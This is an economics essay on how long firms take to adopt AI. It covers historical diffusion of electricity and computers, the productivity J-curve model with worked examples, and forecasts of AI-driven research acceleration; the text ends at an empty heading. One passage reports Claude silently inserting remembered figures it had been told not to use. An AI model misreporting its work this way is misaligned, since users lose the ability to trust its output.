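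This seems to favour a short delay for AI, but Comin and Hobijn measured when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most firms there use it well. Comin and Martí Mestieri later separated the two and found that poor countries had narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but the gap in how intensively they use them had widened.

Historians of electricity disagree over Britain for a similar reason. David and Wright write that by the end of the 1930s electric power had spread as far in British manufacturing as in American. Ristuccia and Solomou dispute this, because British factories still used far less electricity per worker than American ones. They suggest that use had become widespread in Britain without becoming intensive. AI has spread quickly, but growth depends on how intensively firms use it, and there is less evidence that firms reach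 intensive use faster than they did with earlier technologies.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known case for applying this history to AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean minor. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organizations. They argue that adoption can go no faster than organizations and institutions can change, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The figures are two years old, but having used a tool is still different from using it for much of one's work.

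In slides summarizing *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and advises governments to promote its spread. He and Kapoor have since answered their critics in a guide to the essay. According to daily.dev's summary, *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, they maintain that integrating AI into real work takes time even though anyone can get access to it instantly. They also say they struggle to find common ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years, because the two sides disagree about what causes technology to change society.

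Instant access weakens the comparison with electricity, because the wait for cheap power was a large part of that delay. Firms still need time to reorganize. On the evidence above, that took large firms five to seven years with computers and factories about ten years with cheap power. Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" could still be right for the whole economy, because firms start at different times and many need several attempts, but it looks too long for the firms that move first.

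A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum disputes the comparison in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed their brains, and the critic asks what will be left for them if machines replace brain power too. On the critic's reading, Narayanan expects steady progress over the next few decades towards something like AGI that could do much of what people do, and the critic doubts that "normal" is the right word for it.

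The objection also affects the length of the delay. In every case above, people such as General Electric's salesmen and the managers of spinning mills worked out the new arrangements. An AI that could do this work might shorten the delay a great deal, but it would not remove every cause. Factory owners in 1905 kept their old buildings mainly because replacing them was not profitable, and a better plan for the new factory would not necessarily have changed that.

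## The productivity J-curve as a model

In the historical cases, firms spent years on training, new layouts and new ways of working before productivity clearly rose. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson turned this pattern into a formal model in *The Productivity J-Curve*, first circulated in 2018 and published in 2021. Economists can use the model to calculate the size of the errors in official productivity growth.

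### Two omissions with opposite effects

The accounts don't count an insurer's approval rules as output when staff write them, or as an input when the rules later help to settle claims.

The model starts from the earlier formula for measured TFP growth, $g_A = g_Y - s_K g_K - s_L g_L$, in which output, capital and labour are the recorded amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add intangibles to both sides. True output is recorded output plus the value of the new intangible assets that firms build in the same year. Four more symbols are needed:

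- $s_I$ is the share of true output that consists of unrecorded intangible investment, and $g_I$ is the growth rate of that investment.
- $s_U$ is the share of true output that goes to the owners of the existing stock of unrecorded intangible capital, and $g_U$ is the growth rate of that stock.

True output then grows at $(1-s_I)g_Y + s_I g_I$, an average of the two kinds of output weighted by size. Because true output is larger than recorded output, recorded capital and labour receive smaller shares of it, $(1-s_I)s_K$ and $(1-s_I)s_L$. The intangible stock is now an input as well, so its contribution $s_U g_U$ has to come off. Collecting the terms gives true TFP growth, $g_A^*$:

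$$g_A^* = (1-s_I)\,g_A + s_I g_I - s_U g_U$$

Since $s_I$ is usually a few percent, the first term is close to $g_A$, and a simpler version is accurate enough for most purposes:

$$\text{true growth} \approx \text{measured growth} + s_I g_I - s_U g_U$$

The product $s_I g_I$ is the yearly *increase* in hidden investment, as a share of output. An insurer that moves 5% of its staff hours from settling claims to writing rules has lower measured growth in the year of the move. If it keeps the same hours on rules the next year, its measured output is still lower than it would have been, but the move no longer reduces measured growth.

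### Two worked cases

Early in the adoption of a new technology, hidden investment grows fast while the stock of hidden capital is still small. Suppose hidden investment is 4% of output and grows by 30% a year, while the stock earns 2% of output and grows by 10%. Leaving out the investment lowers measured productivity growth by 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 points, and leaving out the stock raises it by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points, so measured growth is too low by about 1.0 point. If the official figure is 1%, true growth is about 2% (1.96% by the exact formula).

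Years later, the investment has levelled off and the stock is large. Hidden investment is 5% of output and grows by 3%, while the stock earns 8% of output and grows by 10%. Multiplying each share by its growth rate gives 0.15 points for the investment and 0.8 points for the stock, so measured growth is too high by about 0.65 points. If the official figure is 2%, true growth is about 1.35%, or 1.25% by the exact formula.

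This error dips below zero and later rises above it, which gives the curve its J shape. The *level* of measured productivity stays too low for much longer than its growth rate does. Five years like the first case would leave official TFP about 5% below its true level, and closing the gap would take almost eight years like the second.

### Estimating assets that nobody records

The national accounts contain none of the four new quantities, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors infer them from share prices, which reflect intangible assets that balance sheets omit. If investors price firms correctly, a firm's market value $V$ is a sum over the recorded types of asset:

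$$V = q_1 K_1 + q_2 K_2 + \dots$$

$K_1$, $K_2$ and so on are the recorded amounts of each asset, and each $q$ is the market value associated with one recorded dollar of that asset. A $q$ of 1 means nothing is hidden. A $q$ of 2 means each recorded dollar comes with another dollar of hidden assets, or of installation and adjustment costs that a competitor would also have to pay.

The economists estimated $q$ by regression, a statistical method for separating the contributions of several factors, on about 268,000 yearly observations of listed American companies from 1962 to 2017. Each dollar of total assets was associated with almost exactly one dollar of market value. Each dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) was associated with $2.73 of market value in the simplest regression and $2.16 when they compared each firm with itself over time. The R&D estimate fell to $1.51 when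 they also accounted for accumulated spending on sales and administration, which may be a kind of intangible capital too.

They had no comparable company data on computers and software, so they assumed a $q$ of 10 for both. They based this on earlier research by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, which found about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of $4. A $q$ of 10 implies nine dollars of unrecorded intangible capital for every dollar of recorded capital.

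To get from values to growth rates, they assumed that hidden investment grows as fast as the recorded investment it accompanies. They also assumed that the hidden stock grows as fast as ordinary capital, which simplifies the formula to

$$g_A^* = (1-s_I)\,g_A + s_I\,(g_I - g_K)$$

The hidden stock has no separate term here because statisticians usually count all non-labour income as a return on recorded capital. The ordinary capital term therefore already includes part of the hidden stock's contribution.

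This second assumption probably makes the results for software too large. Software investment has typically grown much faster than other investment, so the intangible stock that goes with it has probably outgrown ordinary capital. In an invented example, if income from that stock were 6% of output and the stock grew five percentage points a year faster than other capital, true growth would be 0.3 points a year below the estimate. That is as large as the whole correction the economists report for software at the end of 2016.

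### Results for R&D, computers and software

| Asset | Hidden value per recorded dollar | True TFP level compared with the official level |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | About $1, estimated from share prices | 1.6% lower (end of 2017) |
| Computer hardware | $9, assumed | 3.2% higher (end of 2016) |
| Software | $9, assumed | 12.4% higher (start of 2017) |

R&D is a large investment that comes with a lot of unmeasured intangible capital, but it causes hardly any error in measured TFP growth because firms have invested in it at a steady rate for decades. Hardware investment grew quickly in the 1990s and then slowed, and by the end of the period this led official statistics to overstate TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Software investment kept growing, and at the end of the 1990s the unmeasured intangible investment that accompanied it led official statistics to understate TFP growth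 by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year.

After adjusting for both hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The gap was already 11.3% at the end of 2004, so most of it opened during the computer boom.

The J-curve does not explain why measured productivity growth has been so slow since 2004. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 points. Adjusted for hidden investment, growth fell from 2.20% to 0.71%, a drop of 1.49 points. The official figures were too low in both periods, but by more in the earlier one. This result assumes a constant $q$. If each dollar of software had needed more reorganization in recent years, the correction for those years would be larger.

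"The Productivity J-Curve" gives only a rough calculation for AI. US output growth fell from an average of 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017. By the paper's calculation, $107 billion of unrecorded AI investment would account for the missing 0.55 percentage points in 2017. Recorded corporate investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016, so this would require $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment for each recorded dollar, which the paper describes as not implausible.

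This calculation understates the hidden investment needed for the J-curve to explain the shortfall. In their own model, a constant $107 billion a year of hidden investment would lower measured growth only in the first year. To keep growth 0.55 points lower, hidden investment would have to rise by about $107 billion every year. They doubted that AI explained much of the shortfall before 2017 and concluded that its effect on the statistics was small but growing.

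### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed firms in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 2006 to 2020. They estimated a $q$ for software instead of assuming one. In the United States, software-related intangibles led statisticians to understate TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year. With R&D and organizational capital included, the understatement reached 1.6 points in 2019. The error from software was below 0.4 points in most years in Germany and Britain, and almost zero in France and Japan.

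These estimates also have weaknesses. The researchers had no software figures for individual firms, so they multiplied each firm's total assets by its industry's average software share. When a country's estimated $q$ was below 1 or statistically insignificant, they replaced it with the five-country average. They report that setting such values to 1 instead, which means no hidden investment, does not change their conclusions.

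*Unveiling the J-curve*, by Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, provides a check that does not depend on share prices. It uses Belgian records of transactions between businesses to measure what firms spent on software, R&D, design, training and organization. It finds a firm-level J-curve, and returns on intangibles well above those on ordinary inputs. Firms often book this spending as goods and services used up in production, which lowers their measured value added at the time.

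None of these three groups isolated AI. The five-country data stop in 2020, before firms began using generative AI widely, and Bounfour and his co-authors could not measure AI skills, which may be the largest part of firms' AI investment.

In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) counted intangible investment directly and split its effect into productivity gains in making software and the benefit to other industries of having more software to work with. Together these accounted for half of the 2% annual growth in American output per hour from 2017 to 2024. They project that AI could add as much as one percentage point a year to growth in output per hour in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Their figure for 2017–2024 covers all software, though, most of which had little to do with AI.

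They also expect AI to affect the statistics sooner than earlier technologies did, because it enters an activity that is already large. Software production and delivery make up about 4% of output in some economies, a share that steam engine production in Britain reached only in the 1860s, about a century after steam came into use. In the J-curve formula, a larger starting share means that a boom in hidden AI investment would depress official growth more and that the later overstatement would also be larger.

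### Profits that look like capital

The method counts any market value above the cost of a firm's recorded assets as intangible capital. But a firm can also be worth more than its assets because it has little competition and can charge high prices. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors rule this out by assuming perfect competition. For an online platform with $100 million of software and a market value of $1 billion, they would count $900 million of intangible capital. If half of that is the value of future monopoly profits, the true figure is $450 million.

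Comparing a firm with itself over time removes the effect of any market power that stays constant, but not the effect of market power that comes from the firm's software. Large technology companies quite likely get market power from their software, and they account for a lot of software investment.

Similarly, well-run firms may buy more computers and also be worth more for other reasons, so their high value per dollar of software does not mean that another dollar of software would bring nine dollars of hidden investment.

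The software estimate assumes nine dollars of hidden investment for every recorded dollar, and the correction to TFP is nearly proportional to that ratio. With one hidden dollar per recorded dollar, the correction would be around 1.5% rather than 12.4%. The evidence that software has a J-curve is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how deep the curve is.

Share prices can also be wrong. If investors are too optimistic about AI, the estimate of hidden AI capital would rise even if firms had built none. The method can underestimate hidden capital too, because it misses any intangible investment that does not accompany a recorded asset. This matters for AI because many firms rent it. An insurer that pays a monthly fee for a language model may record no investment, which leaves nothing to multiply by $q$. According to Brookings' *Counting AI*, firms expense most of what they spend on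 building models, cleaning data, developing prompts and testing systems.

### What is lost during the dip

In the model, when firms build intangible capital, measured TFP falls but true TFP does not. An insurer whose staff write rules instead of settling claims is producing something just as valuable, but the statistics don't count it. If mismeasurement were the only effect, AI adoption would cause no loss of output, only a delay before economists could see the gains.

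Households and customers would still notice a delay, because they cannot consume intangible assets such as approval rules. They get the additional claims handling, goods and services only once those assets are in place. For a forecast of AI-driven growth, the important number is how long the assets take to build. The accounting formula has no term for this, because it takes the growth of hidden investment as given and calculates the resulting measurement error.

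Some of the spending also creates nothing. If an insurer abandons its claims project after a year, the staff time is a real loss, but a fixed $q$ of 10 would still count nine dollars of intangible capital for every dollar of software the project used. Data on individual factories, discussed in a later section, point to a real dip in output as well as one caused by mismeasurement.

### Has the harvest begun?

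Brynjolfsson thinks the American economy is now past the bottom of the curve. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that the country is entering a "harvest phase". According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, almost double the ten-year average of 1.4%. The article also notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

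Others see nothing unusual in the 2025 figures. An Economist article in The Nightly, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, estimated growth of about 1.9%, just below the long-run average, before official figures were published. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the whole measured pickup in TFP to slower growth in labour input. This leaves a slightly negative contribution from technology, unless intangible capital is badly mismeasured. Such mismeasurement is central to the J-curve model, so these statistics cannot settle the disagreement.

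The model also implies that the "harvest" is less encouraging than it sounds, because official figures overstate TFP growth in that phase, when firms are using capital that the accounts never recorded. If Brynjolfsson is right, part of the recent acceleration is a return on past investment, and true TFP growth is lower than the official figure.

The timing is also odd if the harvest comes from AI. Measured growth is too high only when hidden investment has slowed relative to the stock already built. Most of the European insurers that EIOPA found using generative AI had not got past a proof of concept, and such firms should still be increasing their hidden investment. A harvest from the software and reorganization of the 2010s fits the model better, though Bounfour and his colleagues found that American firms were still in the build-up phase in 2019.

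### What would refute it

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say that their equations do not determine how the error in measured productivity changes over time, although the economics make a J shape likely. Defenders of the model can therefore attribute slow growth to investment and fast growth to the returns on it. They can also explain why some countries show no curve, since Bounfour and his colleagues conclude from the small errors in continental Europe and Japan that firms there have been reluctant to reorganize. Used this way, the J-curve can excuse any disappointment with AI, even if the real cause is that AI's gains are small.

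But a large dip could last several years but not several decades. Under the formula, hiding one point of growth every year requires hidden investment to rise by at least 1% of output every year. In the United States, where output is roughly $30 trillion, that means about $300 billion more each year, so after five years hidden investment would be $1.5 trillion a year higher. Channels TV's *AI Boom Drives Intangible Investment To Record Level* (2026) reports an estimate by the UN agency WIPO and Luiss Business School that American investment in intangibles of all kinds was nearly $5 trillion in 2025. An increase equal to 30% of that total would be hard to miss, even if firms expensed all of it.

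Several findings would count against the J-curve as an explanation for slow AI-driven growth. One would be that firms use AI for much of their work but spend little on training, data or new processes. The economists accept a version of this test, since they write that a technology that does not generate significant intangibles is not, at that moment, general-purpose. Another would be that measured productivity fails to accelerate in the years after spending on reorganization levels off, which would suggest the spending created little of value. A third would be that firms that reorganized early are no more productive years later than similar firms that did not.

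The Federal Reserve (2026) describes the usual sequence for a general-purpose technology and lists public indicators for each step. The technology improves and gets cheaper, then firms adopt it and invest, and measured productivity rises only after that. If productivity rose before firms had invested much, the cause would probably be something other than returns on earlier intangible investment.

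Economists could run these tests properly if they had separate data on AI spending. Brookings recommends that the United States record AI investment as its own category in the national accounts and publish an index of AI use by industry, based on the usage data that AI providers already collect. Until then, surveys and accounts of individual firms are better evidence on the delay than national productivity figures.

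## The case that AI will shorten its own adoption

When factories electrified, people had to work out new layouts, redesign the machine tools and train the workers. AI can write software and documents, so it could do part of this work itself. Some people in the AI industry therefore think electricity and computers are a poor guide to how long firms will need to adopt AI. They make four arguments, any of which could be right even if the others are wrong.

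### AI that fits into existing jobs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee five minutes into the job. The model had no information about the company, could work on a problem for only the equivalent of a few minutes, and could barely use a computer. He expected developers to fix these limits by about 2027. Models would read a company's documents and messages, learn to plan and correct their own work over weeks, and use ordinary programs through the screen.

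Aschenbrenner calls the result a drop-in remote worker. A firm could take one on without redesigning anything, because its processes already suit someone who reads email, joins calls and uses the company's software. An insurer has to define data fields for a program that can't read free text, but an AI worker could read the letters and medical reports in a claim file as an adjuster does. He thinks this worker might arrive while firms are still adapting to weaker AI.

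AI may even be easier for a firm to take on than a new employee. In a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that an AI can read a company's whole message archive in minutes. Its copies can share what they know, and a firm that has vetted one copy can add more without the usual risk of a bad hire.

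Patel infers that slow adoption mostly reflects what AI still cannot do. Employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages despite the trouble of hiring them, so AI that matched human workers ought to spread easily. He tried giving models simple text tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, but still hired people for them. The models did a "seven-out-of-ten job", and he could not coach them to improve as he could an employee. If he is right, the adoption lag for many jobs has not started yet, and it may be short when it does.

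Amodei replied that the lag is real even for products that are easy to install. A developer can set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with little effort, yet large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups. Their legal and security departments have to approve it, executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers have to plan how to roll it out to 3,000 developers. His account still points to a delay of months or a few years, at least for a tool that requires few other changes.

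A drop-in AI worker also leaves the old process in place. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large motor but kept their shafts got only a small part of the gain from electricity. AI workers could bring early savings on labour while the larger gains still required reorganization. They also cannot take every job in an existing process, because some jobs are legally reserved for licensed people. Texas, for example, reserves the adjustment of insurance losses for licensed adjusters.

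The technology was also not quite ready in early 2026. Amodei said that AI's unreliable use of computers was one of the obstacles to deployment, although scores on OSWorld, which tests this skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months.

### AI that does the reorganizing

AI could also build the intangible capital it needs. At an insurer, an AI agent could read past claims and draft a definition of "treatment complete", write the code that connects the policy database to the payments system, and train adjusters on realistic cases. Amodei made a limited version of this argument in the interview with Patel. He gave the example of a firm whose old program for checking software before release no longer suits the way the firm works with AI. The model can rewrite that program, he said, but someone has to tell it to, and that takes time.

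How much time AI saves depends on which steps it can speed up. Suppose an insurer needs twelve months to change how it handles claims. Documentation, programming and training take nine of them, and approvals and decisions take the other three. If AI does the nine months of work five times as fast, the project takes 1.8 + 3 = 4.8 months. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take three months. If approvals and decisions took nine of the twelve months instead, a fivefold speedup of the other work would shorten the project only to 9.6 months.

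In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Bloomberg's podcast *Odd Lots* that the company's engineers were writing about eight times as much code as in 2021–2024. According to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, this broke the system that adds new code to the company's software, and the engineers turned to repairing it. Clark expects the same pattern elsewhere, with AI speeding up one part of production, another part failing, and people fixing it before the next speed-up. He also dropped a plan to hire engineers for a new legal research team because the legal scholars could get most of their engineering support from Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

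People also have to check what AI produces. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said on the same podcast that he asked Claude to download official statistics. Claude could not get the data from before 2019, so it filled in figures it remembered from training without telling him, even though he had repeatedly told it not to do this. McCrory noticed because he knew what such data should look like. An AI documenting a claims process could similarly invent an approval rule, and only someone who knew the real rule would catch it.

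Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, extend the argument to factories and machines. They call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and has reached about 15% for short periods. Erdil and Besiroglu find it plausible that an economy could double the 15% rate with AI helping to expand its capital stock. They do not estimate how much AI would help, so their argument is a reason to take fast growth seriously but does not show how much AI would shorten the delay.

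### New firms that replace old ones

The economy can change even if most existing firms do not. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that slow adoption buys time but only postpones the disruption. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei expects start-ups to help hesitant companies use AI and to replace those that still do not change. Whole organizations might then disappear before individual jobs do, because new firms would need far fewer people.

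Clark compares this with electricity, which transformed the economy only when firms built new factories designed around it. He sees young firms building themselves around AI in the same way, while large ones need enormous conviction to overcome their own bureaucracy. But large firms have more data and can apply a good system to far more work.

If new firms matter most, the delay depends on how fast they grow. Suppose firms built around AI have 1% of an industry's sales, and total sales stay constant. If their sales double every year, they will have half the market in a little under six years. At 30% growth a year, which is still fast, they will need about fifteen.

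The historical evidence only partly supports this argument. The factory boom of the 1920s did spread electric production, but the least productive French cotton mills took decades to disappear. Entry is also harder in some industries, such as insurance, where a new firm needs a licence and enough capital to pay claims, than in others, such as software. The firm-level data discussed later bear on whether young firms gain more from AI than old ones.

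### A rising cost of delay

Firms and governments may put up with a delay that costs them little but fight one that costs them a lot. Erdil and Besiroglu use a simple model to show how quickly the cost could rise. Let $f$ be the share of tasks that people still do, and let AI do the rest cheaply and in practically unlimited quantity. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, automation multiplies output by

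$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is a negative number that sets how strongly scarce tasks hold back output. With $\rho = -1$ the multiple is $1/f^2$, which is in the middle of the range that Davidson's simplified formulas give. Automating the first 10% of tasks then raises output by 23%. Going from 80% to 90% quadruples it, from 25 to 100 times the original level.

Growth therefore comes late and then very fast, even if automation is steady. If AI takes over ten percentage points of tasks every four years, output grows by about 5% a year in the first four years and about 41% a year in the four years before automation reaches 90%. That rate of automation is close to the slowest that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, 30 to 40 years from AI's first visible effect on growth to full automation. They estimate how quickly AI could become able to do the work, without including any adoption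 lag, and they concede that long delays are possible.

In this model, a country that lets AI do 80% of tasks and reserves the next 10% for people gives up three-quarters of the output it could have. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such losses, together with military competition, to weaken regulation. They think controls on AI will be less like the regulation of nuclear power and more like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons but did not stop it. They also cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints despite export bans, and skilled workers left despite a ban on emigration.

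The British example shows that it is hard to keep a valuable technology from foreigners who want it. It is much weaker evidence about rules that voters support in their own country, such as one requiring a person to approve an insurer's decision. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves list how a technology's value affects regulatory delay as an open question. Amodei is pessimistic about the speed of government, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

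There is better evidence that companies cut their internal delays when a product is valuable enough to them. Amodei told Patel that many businesses found Claude Code so productive that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process, and moved much faster than when Anthropic had offered them only direct access to its models. This is a seller's account of its own customers, but it compares two products from the same company.

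Very capable AI might also shorten the delay by reaching the market all at once after a period of private use, or by persuading regulators. These two possibilities made Davidson unsure of his ten-year estimate. But in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* he also gives a reason to doubt a sudden release: other companies may specialize in AI for ordinary businesses while the leaders concentrate on research.

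### What users and revenue can show

People who expect a short delay point to how fast AI has already spread. In the August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, two in five American adults were using generative AI. According to Ojha, Amodei says businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. Anthropic's annualized revenue (current sales projected over a full year) went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Amodei said January 2026 alone added a few billion more.

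These figures show that people want AI, but an employee can use a chatbot every day without the employer changing any of its processes. An insurer's staff, for example, could all use one to write letters while each claim still went through the same approvals. AI also accounted for only a small share of work hours in the 2024 survey.

Revenue measures what customers spend, whether or not they have reorganized. A firm pays for a pilot project that it later abandons, and a developer who runs ten agents instead of one pays more without anyone else at the firm working differently. Much of the growth also comes from coding, which Amodei said on the podcast Cheeky Pint had grown faster than any other use. He called this a statement about "societal diffusion". But software is an unusually easy case because, as Patel points out, much of what a programmer needs to know is already in the code, where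 a model can read it. Fast adoption in software therefore does not show how long a hospital or an insurer will take.

The amounts were also still small compared with the value of the work that AI might replace. Annualized revenue of $10 billion was 0.02% of the $50 trillion that employers pay in wages. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 250-fold to reach 5%, well beyond the range over which anyone has observed the trend. Amodei himself guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

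### Doubts inside Anthropic

Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any previous technology, but "not infinitely fast". In the interview with Patel, he said that AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a data center" might arrive within one to two years. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or five years later at most, though he doubted it would take that long.

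Amodei's spending plans reflect this uncertainty. Anthropic has to order computing power one to two years ahead. If it bought enough for $1 trillion of yearly revenue and then earned $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) reported that this is why he spends more cautiously than competitors. He would have less reason to hold back if he were certain that adoption would be immediate.

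Clark is more doubtful about the economy as a whole. He said in September 2026, in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, that AI would keep improving very quickly but that its spread would "likely be more challenging than people think". Three months earlier, in the *Odd Lots* interview, he had predicted that a jump in capability might cause sudden adoption, and that within a year or two he would be showing officials a steep curve for some part of the economy. Both statements could be true if AI transforms a few industries quickly while most others take much longer.

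McCrory's reasons for expecting delay resemble those of the economists who study intangible capital. When businesses use Claude for very complex tasks, they have to supply disproportionately more background information. Large firms often keep that information in separate systems or behind legal barriers, and some of it is known only to employees. He said it was an open question whether large firms would restructure quickly enough or newer firms would displace them. His estimate that AI will add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth assumes that current models and ways of using them take a decade to spread.

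Anthropic's staff have a commercial interest in predicting rapid adoption, because such predictions attract investors, and in blaming slow results on customers rather than on the product. Clark's caution is somewhat more credible than a prediction of instant change because it is less likely to attract investors, but it is still consistent with blaming customers for slow results.

### The claims that need to be true

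Forecasts of AI's effect on work differ partly because of unknowns such as the speed of adoption and firms' ability to adapt, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes. The case for a short delay depends on these more specific claims:

- Firms can give an AI worker the access and background knowledge a new employee gets, without first rebuilding their data systems.
- Most of the time firms spend on reorganization goes into work that AI can do, such as programming and documentation, rather than into approvals and negotiations.
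- People can check AI's documentation and software much faster than they could produce them.
- Firms built around AI can roughly double their sales every year outside software too, and existing firms cannot block them.
- Companies and governments remove obstacles within a few years when the cost of delay rises, even where the public supports the rules.
- AI spending spreads from coding to other work, and the firms that spend more also change their processes.

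## The case that takeoff does not wait for the wider economy

Some forecasters accept that hospitals and insurers will take years to reorganize around AI and still expect its capabilities to take off quickly. They argue that the companies developing the most capable models can use them to build better ones without waiting for anyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two each leading American AI company's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AIs. Slow adoption elsewhere would then delay AI's effect on economic output without slowing the growth of its capabilities.

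### The loop inside a laboratory

AI helps researchers write code and run experiments, so they find better algorithms sooner. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and that model helps more with the next round of research.

The adoption lag should be short in AI research, because the laboratories that build AI also use it and a program can check much of the work. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI research to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy. He guesses that when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it will already have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

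Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether an acceleration in AI progress could be self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue without any growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Even full automation of research would not guarantee this, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

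They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency goes with a rise of about 0.065 points. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assume that 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency. The loop is then self-sustaining if

$$1 \times 6.5 \times \varepsilon > 1$$

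where $\varepsilon$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. The threshold is about 0.15, or 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching between them made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using AI, and models had improved by 16 points since early 2025. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives roughly 0.09. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the return per point has been rising. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but may become so soon.

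A loop below the threshold still speeds up research. At 9% per point, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If staff and computing power kept growing at their old rates, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.5 times as fast as without the loop. If the engineers' true gain were 1.5-fold, that multiple would be only about 1.2.

Each round also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the generation time and shows that capabilities cannot grow without limit by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first round took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into a year. But if training and testing a new model always took at least a month, there could be at most twelve rounds a year, though progress could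 still be very fast.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

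Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude examined how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic's own product did the grading. The index also measures who does the work rather than how much faster it gets done. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and did not help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)).

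In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed a similar milestone that month, saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028.

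AI does less well where people have already found the easy improvements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, based a test on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimized version. At the human rate, $10,000 would pay for an improvement of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions, The Decoder reports.

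### Whether progress has sped up

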